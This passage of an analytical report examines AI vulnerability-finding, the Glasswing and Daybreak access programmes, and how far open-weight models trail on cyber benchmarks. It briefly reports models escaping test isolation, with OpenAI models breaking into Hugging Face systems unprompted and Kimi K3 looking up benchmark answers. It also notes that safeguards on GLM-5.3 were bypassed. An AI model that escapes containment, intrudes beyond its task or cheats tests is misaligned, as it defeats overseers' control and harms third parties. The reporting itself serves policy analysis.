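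If attackers and defenders find flaws independently and the program has 10,000 of them, even excellent repair achieves almost nothing. But if both sides find the same 600, the result is the same whether the program has 1,000 flaws or 10,000. So defenders could gain from searching first even if Schneier is right that flaws are plentiful, as long as attackers' models lead them to the same ones. Attackers could respond by using a different model or searching somewhere else. They also wouldn't spend time rediscovering flaws that had been repaired, so they could use that time to find new ones.

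A count of remaining flaws can also overstate or understate the benefit of repairs. One flaw may be enough to break into a simple system, in which case even 60 remaining flaws are too many. If an attack needs several flaws at once, as attacks on Firefox usually do, the count understates the benefit. For example, if an attack needs three different flaws and repairs reduce the attackers' supply from 600 to 276, about 90% of the possible combinations no longer work.

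### When both sides search harder

The example fixes how much each side searches. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when both sides search more, which is also what happens when AI makes searching cheaper. In their model, the two sides find flaws independently, programmers add no new ones, and defenders remove every flaw they find. If a program has *N* flaws, attackers find *A* and defenders find *D*, attackers can expect to hold

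*A × (N − D) / N.*

If a program has 1,000 flaws and attackers and defenders each find 100 at random, attackers will have about 90 that defenders missed. That number rises to about 250 if each side finds 500, then falls to about 90 if each finds 900 and to zero if each finds all 1,000. More searching helps attackers at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, but it eventually helps defenders, because they have found most of the flaws attackers could use. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) attributes this pattern to an attacker's ability to use any flaw the defender has missed and to the limited number of flaws in a system that doesn't change.

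The turn in the defenders' favour depends heavily on whether they repair the flaws they find. If they repair only a share *r* of them, the formula becomes *A × (N − rD) / N*. When both sides search equally hard, the number left to attackers now peaks when each has found *N / 2r* flaws. With 90% repair, that is about 556 of the 1,000 flaws. With 50% repair, the peak comes only when both sides have found everything, and below 50% it is never reached. At 20% repair, attackers would have 800 usable flaws once both sides had found everything. In this model, if repair rates stay that low, giving both sides better search tools helps attackers.

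Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automated searching was ambiguous. More discovery could help attackers at first, but automated tools might overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, which would help defenders. They expected defenders to be clearly ahead in the long run if tools could find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. Their formula leaves out early access, which lets defenders search while attackers are still using weaker tools. Defenders might get past the dangerous middle stage before attackers reach it, though they would have to repair flaws as well as find them in that time.

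### Searching everything or searching one place

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula assumes that finding a flaw costs both sides the same. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, argues that the costs could favour attackers. The most capable AI increasingly needs a lot of computing power for each use. Defenders may be unable to afford the best models across everything they have to protect, while an attacker can afford to run one on a single part. If defenders can search only 60% of the code, and attackers can tell which 40% they skipped and search only that, the two sides will find no flaws in common, however similar their models are.

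CNAS's argument is less convincing for widely shared programs, because one good search can protect everyone who uses them and several companies can share the cost. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. Rival attackers who keep their discoveries secret each have to pay for their own search. The argument is much stronger for a hospital's in-house software, which only one organisation defends. Attackers also don't always have the easier task. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists needing only one success as an advantage for attackers, but their need to get through every defence as an advantage for defenders.

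CNAS also expects unreliable AI to hurt defenders more than attackers, because an attacker can often tolerate a failed attempt or some unintended damage, while a defender has to keep the system working. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested a similar claim in 23 contests between two AI teams. Each team received an identical vulnerable machine and had 15 minutes to defend its own and break into the other's. Claude Sonnet 4 did both the attacking and the defending.

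Defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while attackers got into the opposing machine in 28.3%. The defenders' advantage disappeared when they also had to keep their services fully available. They did both in only 23.9% of cases, and in 15.2% they also kept every attacker out. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' success rate. Fewer than half of the teams that patched a flaw kept everything running, although some interruptions came from other mistakes, such as breaking the remote login.

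With so few contests, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two sides were equal. The rules also gave defenders one advantage, full control of their own machines, while attackers started with only a network address. Two of the seven researchers work for the company whose software ran the AI teams, and the group uses its results to urge defenders to adopt such tools. Still, the stricter measure is more useful for judging early access, because administrators delay patches that might interrupt a service. The 15-minute limit probably made the defenders perform worse than maintainers would, since maintainers can test a repair before they release it.

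## Who gets early access, and on what terms?

For early access to be useful, the people who get it need to look after software that matters, be able to repair the flaws they find, and keep the model out of other hands. In May 2025, eleven months before Project Glasswing, the American think tank IAPS published a method for choosing them in *Asymmetry by Design*. The paper describes three approaches, which become stricter as models get better at hacking.

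Under the loosest approach, "promote access", a developer opens a model to everyone and encourages defenders to use it, for instance with subsidies. This suits abilities that would add little to what attackers can already do. Under "manage access", the developer checks who users are and gives the more trusted ones more freedom. "Deny by default" is for the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would let a small criminal group do what only a government could do before. The developer can still help some defenders, either by giving the model to a select few or by keeping it in-house and using it to test other organisations' systems for them.

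To choose between the three, a developer first measures the model's skill. The British government's AI Security Institute has a scale from 0 (no ability) to 6 (a well-resourced state), with a human expert at 4. A model's rating is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another is rated 5. The developer also has to allow for cheap improvements that others could make after release.

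The developer next considers how much depends on each defender and how safely that defender could use the model. A company that makes an operating system ranks high on both and could receive a model with few safeguards. A hospital is just as important to its patients but may have nobody who can run or secure such a model, so the developer might help it through a security firm instead. Adding safeguards also makes a model less dangerous, so the developer can offer a restricted version to everyone and limit the unrestricted version to a few users.

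The method's weakness is that it uses skill as a stand-in for risk. A test score doesn't show whether attackers or defenders would gain more from a model, and two companies can look at similar scores and make different decisions.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic initially kept access fairly restricted. On 7 April 2026 it named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could search their own code and open-source programs for vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme.

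Anthropic expected partners to search source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source, secure laptops and other devices, and carry out penetration tests, which are attacks on a system made with its owner's permission. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits for a trial period, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. A thorough search of OpenBSD cost at most about $20,000. At that price, the full $100 million would pay for 5,000 searches.

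Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to two security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million going to the Apache Software Foundation. Only these donations could pay for a maintainer's time, since the credits in the package pay only for use of the model. They are a small share of the package, given that fixing vulnerabilities takes much longer than finding them.

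Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on any repaired flaws it could disclose. The partners would share information with one another as far as they could. Anthropic also planned to work with security organisations on recommendations for disclosing flaws, updating software and automating repairs. It suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such projects.

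On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

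Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if someone attacked it successfully. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours makers of widely used software, where one fix can protect every user. A single town's water utility would rank low, even if it badly needed help.

Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, at least 500 times as many as Glasswing then included. But it said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of models at this level.

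A week later, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, a public Mythos-class model with a blunter safeguard that blocked "dual-use" cyber work, which could help either an attacker or a defender. Glasswing members got Mythos 5. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) introduced a way for business customers to have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested patches, without direct access to the model. Security firms also began building it into their products. Anthropic reasoned that direct access poses the greatest danger, because someone who receives only a patch can't ask the model for an exploit.

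That should work well for a company's private code. It protects open-source code less, since an attacker could also use a list of its unrepaired flaws. Anthropic set aside another $35 million in credits for open-source security at the same time.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its *Cyber Verification Program*, a broader scheme that had previously relaxed the safeguards on the company's less powerful models for approved security professionals. The program now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

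Defense Access is for people who respond to break-ins, analyse malicious software or check whether reported flaws are real. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers and open-source maintainers. They need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

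Red Team Access lets organisations develop exploits and carry out authorised attacks to test systems. Anthropic asks for evidence of competence. A testing firm can show either a recent credit for a vulnerability listed in the public CVE catalogue or a recognised accreditation. A company's own testing team needs proof of both its testers' skills and the company's security programme. The organisation must attest that it carries out background checks and controls the devices its staff use, and no more than 75 people may have access.

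Specialized Access is for high-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids, flight operating systems and the infrastructure that moves money between banks. It has a limit of 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without new approval for current models. A newcomer can't qualify just by running critical infrastructure, and Anthropic thinks Defense Access is enough for most such organisations. Anthropic's choices in April and June therefore still give some organisations an advantage.

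Anthropic bars members of every tier from using the models for extortion, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data or attacks that knock services offline. It normally keeps members' data to check for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

Approval covers only an organisation's own security work. A security firm that wants to use the models for clients needs separate approval for each service, and one of its officers has to sign off on the application. Anthropic can remove firms that serve clients without permission. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also gives reasons for turning organisations away, including the risk that someone could compel them to give up access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement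 customers.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme two months before Glasswing. The programme focused on the difficulty of judging a request by its wording. A maintainer and an attacker might both ask a model to find vulnerabilities in some code, so a filter that blocks the attacker will often block the maintainer too. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI offered to relax its restrictions for people who verified their identity, invited selected security teams to ask for more permissive models, and committed $10 million in credits.

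On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it would expand its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026) notes that individuals verified themselves with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. The most trusted users could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI first offered this model to a limited group of security companies, organisations and researchers.

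Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating companies. Eight were banks or investment firms, and five were already Glasswing partners: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI also gave the model to the American and British governments' AI testing institutes so they could assess its abilities and safeguards.

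In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) clarified the graduated system. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals when they triaged flaws, analysed malicious software or tested patches. Safeguards still blocked them from using it to steal passwords, hide inside a system, deploy malicious software or attack other people's systems. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration tests and similar work. OpenAI intended this version to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, but not to be much more capable.

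In August OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue covers most defensive work, while Daybreak Red adds specialised cyber models for vulnerability research and authorised attacks. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. Organisations go through a business check by Persona and then a review by OpenAI. Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation needs separate approval for the most powerful cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, which by default accepts automated requests only from approved network addresses.

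The usual safeguards apply until an administrator switches on the relaxed ones for particular staff or projects. OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within the approved scope, which is limited to systems they own or have explicit permission to test. A paid contract doesn't guarantee Daybreak approval, and approval doesn't exempt an organisation from data retention.

Members can't use ordinary Daybreak access to serve customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme that lets security companies and consultancies do so. The partner uses the model on the customer's behalf and keeps control of it, with safeguards that can include logging, monitoring and agreed limits on what to test. This is one way to reach hospitals and water utilities that can't run the models themselves, but TechInformed points out that it also shifts more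 of the oversight risk onto the intermediaries.

By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) then committed $1 billion in subsidised access, plus training and technical help, and aimed to use it up within six months. Water systems, electricity operators, local governments, smaller banks and open-source maintainers have priority. OpenAI started with organisations that had large responsibilities and few resources, which is nearly the reverse of Glasswing's early selection of organisations whose failure would affect the most people.

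In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also urged governments to require AI developers, the companies that host models, the businesses that offer them to the public, and users to secure the systems they control. It called the head start the "defender's window" and asked for public investment in modernising defences.

The blueprint draws partly on OpenAI's own failure. During internal tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and, without being told to target it, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Checking users' identities would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was running the models itself.

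Google, a Glasswing partner, also uses its CodeMender service to give OSS-Fuzz maintainers the results of AI searches for vulnerabilities without giving them the model. Maintainers don't have to meet a maturity requirement or keep a powerful model secure, but they can't direct the search or use the system on other software.

### A small group or many verified users?

The original disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI was partly about whether safeguards work. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published on 14 April, OpenAI judged that its current safeguards were good enough for broad release of its current models, and expected versions of them to be enough for stronger future models. Seven weeks later, Anthropic said that nobody yet had safeguards good enough for models as capable as Mythos Preview. Keeping such a model to a few dozen organisations deprived many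 defenders of it, for little benefit if OpenAI was right. But if Anthropic was right, a broad release would have let attackers use the model before defenders had time to fix their software.

OpenAI and Anthropic also granted access on different principles. OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted to use objective criteria that it could increasingly check automatically. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from limiting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Anthropic started with organisations whose software many others relied on. This approach makes most sense for finding flaws in shared software, and less for private software, which outsiders usually can't search, or for testing and installing patches.

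The two companies' programmes are now much more alike, as the table shows.

| | Glasswing, April to June | Anthropic since October | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Selection by Anthropic; maintainers could apply separately | Application and verification | Application and verification |
| Scale | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | No default user limit in the lowest tier; 75 or 25 per organisation above it | 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September |
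| Individual's best option | Application as an open-source maintainer | Mythos 5.2 with safeguards relaxed for defensive work | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Most permissive access | Mythos Preview for members | High-risk tests of critical systems, after review with the US government | GPT-6 Cyber, after separate approval |
| Main financial help | $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations | $35 million in credits for open-source security | $1 billion in subsidised access and support |

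Anthropic began with the narrower programme but is now more open to independent researchers than OpenAI. It relaxes safeguards on its Mythos models for approved individuals, whereas OpenAI reserves relaxed safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for organisations in Daybreak Red. Describing Anthropic's approach as narrow and OpenAI's as broad was fairly accurate in the spring of 2026 but is now out of date.

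Much defensive work needs no special approval from either company, since anyone can use their general models to review code and write patches. Verification mainly allows work that resembles an attack, such as building an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. The restrictions therefore hinder defenders less than they might seem to, but triage is slower without such proof.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues for wide access with monitoring. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it, so they could gain more from the same tools. Attackers can use open-weight models that are only a few months behind the frontier, and are unlikely to rely on a service whose developer can watch and block them. Saxe also notes that skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation.

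This is a good argument against lasting restrictions, but a weaker one against a short delay. Supporters of early access hope to gain only about a few months, and the greatest change may come from unskilled attackers who can't yet do what experts do. Saxe's point about monitoring is stronger. Someone who misuses a developer's service leaves a record and can lose the account, but the developer can't monitor how people use a downloaded model.

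Commercial advantage is a problem for both approaches. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security companies now compete partly on their access to models, as well as on talent, data and infrastructure. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products, got early access from Anthropic and OpenAI. A rival might offer customers weaker protection simply because it lacks that access. The AI companies also have a commercial interest, since subsidised users may become paying customers. This does not show that they chose partners for commercial reasons. The firms best placed to protect large numbers of people are often also the most valuable customers, so outsiders cannot easily distinguish commercial motives from protective ones.

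Companies still choose who gets access when they broaden it. OpenAI wants objective criteria, but its reviewers also consider how far an applicant could "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves much to their judgment. Governments can also intervene. According to Anthropic, the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call for a larger US government role. They argue that AI companies can't see classified threat intelligence or know which systems federal agencies depend on most. They also point out that the government is responsible for its own software, which Glasswing's partners don't cover. In their plan, officials would negotiate access for agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators, and help them use the models.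 They want cheaper models included too, since Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller ones. Public officials would be more accountable than a company for deciding whom to protect first. But governments also carry out cyberattacks, so giving them a say over access creates a conflict of interest that the memo doesn't resolve.

They also warn that every trusted partner is a target for thieves. An identity check can show who opened an account, but not whether that person will misuse it or lose control of it. Suppose each member organisation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control of an account in any month, independent of the other members. The chance that at least one does so that month is about 5% with 50 members, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and real risks may not be independent, but a developer with thousands of members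 should expect some accounts to end up in the wrong hands.

Limits on each account then matter more than keeping every thief out. A thief can do less damage with an account that can only triage flaws than with one that can build exploits. Anthropic requires access keys in its lowest tier to expire within seven days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful, and it plans to stop allowing these keys in that tier from 15 December. A developer can check each member of a small group more thoroughly, but a thief who gets through may gain access to the most powerful and least restricted model.

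## How long until anyone can download a comparable model?

The length of the head start depends heavily on when someone publishes an open-weight model about as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, because nobody can withdraw a model once others have downloaded its weights. To estimate when that will happen, researchers measure the capability lag, which is how many months later one group of models reaches the same performance as another.

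### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure an open-weight model's lag by scoring it on a set of tests and counting the time between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for general ability. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. Four other prominent open-weight models were 71 to 175 days behind at release.

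By 3 December the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days, although neither model had changed. It had taken 64 days to catch up, and 93 days was the age of the closed model that the best open one could match. That age grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. The head start depends on the time to catch up, but it isn't always clear which of the two a published estimate measures.

The estimate also depends on the starting date. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Defenders had Mythos Preview in April, two months before Anthropic released a public model of that class. Counting from the public release would understate their head start by two months.

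The lag in months between closed and open-weight models is most useful for forecasting when closed models improve steadily. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind the old trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match it, or until March to June 2027. To catch up sooner, they had to improve faster than that trend.

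Test scores can overstate or understate a model's abilities. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, escaped from a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports similar behaviour by another Chinese model in tests by the security company Irregular. A tester who gives a model poor tools will underestimate it, and attackers can improve the tools around a downloaded model without waiting for a new release.

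### The British study of July 2026

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of the lag in hacking ability in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek.

The main test had 70 short tasks, including finding and exploiting flaws, analysing compiled programs and breaking encryption. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and 25 for someone with one to three years' experience. Another 19 called for up to ten years' experience, and the last 8 for more than that. Each model had five attempts at every task.

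At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests and also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber skills.

AISI also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

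GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best at hacking even when it was new, so on this test V4-Pro was at least seven months behind the best models.

AISI summarised the lag as 4 to 7 months. In its unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The lag has probably shortened, but the two ranges overlap and the new one comes from only two models. AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. If the problem is planning, better tools might get the same model further.

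The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched in the study also predate the jump in capability that led to Project Glasswing. They came out in February or earlier, while Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April and brought some of the largest advances AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those advances.

### Did open-weight models make the jump?

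In July it looked as if a comparable downloadable model might take a long time to appear. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Moonshot's new model with the most capable American ones. One test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The model earns credit for each stage it completes toward a working exploit.

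*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24% but far below the 76.2% average of the top American models. The difference was greatest at the final stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The American models reached that stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did.

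On "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed every step in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. The simulation was easier than most real networks because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built path to the end.

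The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary user of the American models would have faced refusals and monitoring, so the gap between what attackers could get from those models and from Kimi K3 was probably smaller than the scores suggest.

Three weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It used the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributed all the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits. Z.ai published the weights after a two-week delay, so anyone could download them from about the end of August.

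Anthropic judged that the head start over open-weight models had ended. On 29 September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

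Anthropic sells closed models and has argued for restricting the most powerful ones, so it has an interest in presenting open-weight rivals as dangerous. But Lambert (2026), who thinks many warnings about open-weight models have been exaggerated, agrees in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold, though he disagrees about how much harm will follow. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, also got GLM-5.3 to build working exploits for Firefox from published fixes that users had not yet received.

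Epoch AI's broader index of cyber tests places GLM-5.3 slightly lower. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 trails Mythos Preview by five points, which is also the difference between GPT-5.4, from March, and GPT-5.5, from April. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests, so a gap of this size may not mean much.

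These two assessments are compatible. GLM-5.3 can be close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, where Mythos Preview stood out most, while remaining weaker across a wider range of tasks. Even without fully matching Mythos Preview, a model that can exploit most of the same flaws ends most of the defenders' advantage.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the lag at 6 to 7 months. This seems longer than the time GLM-5.3 took to approach Mythos Preview, apparently because the figure counts back from October, while GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August. GLM-5.3 scored between the leading closed models from March and April, so its lag at release, which is how Raschka measures it, was about five months, within AISI's range.

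Moonshot has since made a jump similar to Z.ai's. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with much more training, solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, up from 33.3% for K3. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and a version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5%. Moonshot also reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%, so GLM-5.3 is not an isolated case.

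Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models, but it may have caught up with Mythos Preview, which the best closed models had surpassed by October. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 171 on Epoch AI's index, six points above Mythos Preview. A November comparison by the testing company Vals AI found a smaller gap. K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) reports that DeepSeek came only slightly behind Daybreak, OpenAI's restricted cyber model, in attacks on computer networks.

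Hacking ability doesn't consistently spread faster or slower than other abilities. Epoch AI estimates that the average lag in general ability since January 2026 is four months, shorter than its estimate for cyber. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which was about four months behind in cyber skills but six months behind overall.

### The dates

Anthropic gave the first Glasswing members access on 7 April 2026. The table shows when a comparable open-weight model would appear under different lags, and includes the approximate date for GLM-5.3. The last column applies to a flaw that a defender reports on the first day and the maintainer fixes only at Anthropic's 135-day disclosure deadline.

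| Lag | Comparable model available to anyone | Length of head start | Time left to install the fix |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 4 months | 7 August 2026 | 122 days | None; the fix is 13 days late |
| GLM-5.3, about 4.7 months | About 28 August 2026 | 143 days | About 8 days |
| 7 months | 7 November 2026 | 214 days | 79 days |
| 10 months | 7 February 2027 | 306 days | 171 days |

If the lag had been at the slow end of the 2025 range, defenders would have had more than twice as long as they got. Even a three-month difference decides whether a slow fix reaches most users in time or hardly any of them.

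Organisations that joined later also had a shorter head start. The roughly 150 that Anthropic added on 2 June had about 87 days before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, and many of them run equipment that is slow to update.

### How good were the forecasts?

In its April announcement, Anthropic predicted that it would "not be long" before similar capabilities spread. This was right, but too vague to plan around. Ee and Kraprayoon estimated that open-weight models lagged by about eight months, which implied a comparable model in early December. If GLM-5.3 counts as comparable, that date was more than three months too late.

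*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, published by the American think tank CSIS after the US executive order on AI of 2 June, says most assessments suggested that China either already had such capabilities or would develop them in "slightly less than a year". Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 that August fell within this range. But a forecast that runs from the present to the following spring is hard to get wrong, and it gives a hospital or a software company little help in deciding how fast to work.

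CSIS was also forecasting when China would have a comparable model, whether or not it was released publicly. A Chinese company or government agency could have had a model like Mythos Preview for months without outsiders knowing. GLM-5.3's release therefore shows only that China had roughly this capability by that date. Defenders worried about a foreign government may have had a shorter head start than the table suggests. The public release date is more relevant to defenders worried about ordinary criminals.

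The capability spread in stages, although all these forecasts treat its spread as a single event. In July, Kimi K3 could occasionally take over a simulated network but couldn't complete a single exploit on ExploitBench. By the end of August, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits. A company whose main weakness was a poorly protected network therefore had less time than one whose attackers would need to break into a browser.

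### What it costs to run one

Open-weight models are often cheaper to use than the closed models they match. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro.

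Low prices can partly make up for lower skill, because they let an attacker make more attempts. The best closed models completed "The Last Ones" in six or seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 completed it in one. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance, nine attempts give about a 61% chance of at least one success. Kimi K3's true rate could be considerably higher or lower, since ten attempts are too few to estimate it precisely. Repetition also works better in a simulation than against a company whose staff notice the first failed attempts. It is most useful for searching source code or building an exploit on the attacker's own computer, where defenders can't see the failures.

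Extra attempts don't help a model with a step it can never do. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable over long tasks than GLM-5.2 but had no confirmed successes on the company's hardest set. The model made progress in researching the flaws but didn't turn any of them into a proven attack.

People who can download a model may still be unable to run it at home, because the weights have to fit in the computer's memory. Users commonly compress the weights to four bits per parameter, which loses some accuracy and still requires about half a gigabyte per billion parameters. eWeek reports that GLM-5.3's base model has 700 billion parameters, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports 320 billion, so the compressed weights would need about 350 or 160 gigabytes.

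A top gaming card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill eleven cards or five. A small company or a well-funded criminal group could build a machine with that many cards, but few individuals have one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with nearly 3 trillion parameters, would need about 1,500 gigabytes.

This gives defenders only limited protection, because an attacker can rent a large machine by the hour and run the weights there. The rental company could still notice suspicious activity or respond to a complaint from the police, but nobody can do that when the model runs on a private, offline machine.

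Smaller models may soon remove the need to rent hardware. Toner's rule of thumb is that frontier abilities take a couple of years to reach ordinary gaming hardware, which for Mythos Preview would mean around the spring of 2028. Some recent models suggest an earlier date. On a Vals AI leaderboard, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scores 73.69% at 11 cents per test, while GLM-5.3 scores 72.08% at $2.69. A low price usually means that a model does less computation per word, but it doesn't show how much memory the model needs, and the largest open-weight models need more memory than home computers have.

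## Does the least cautious developer decide how long the head start lasts?

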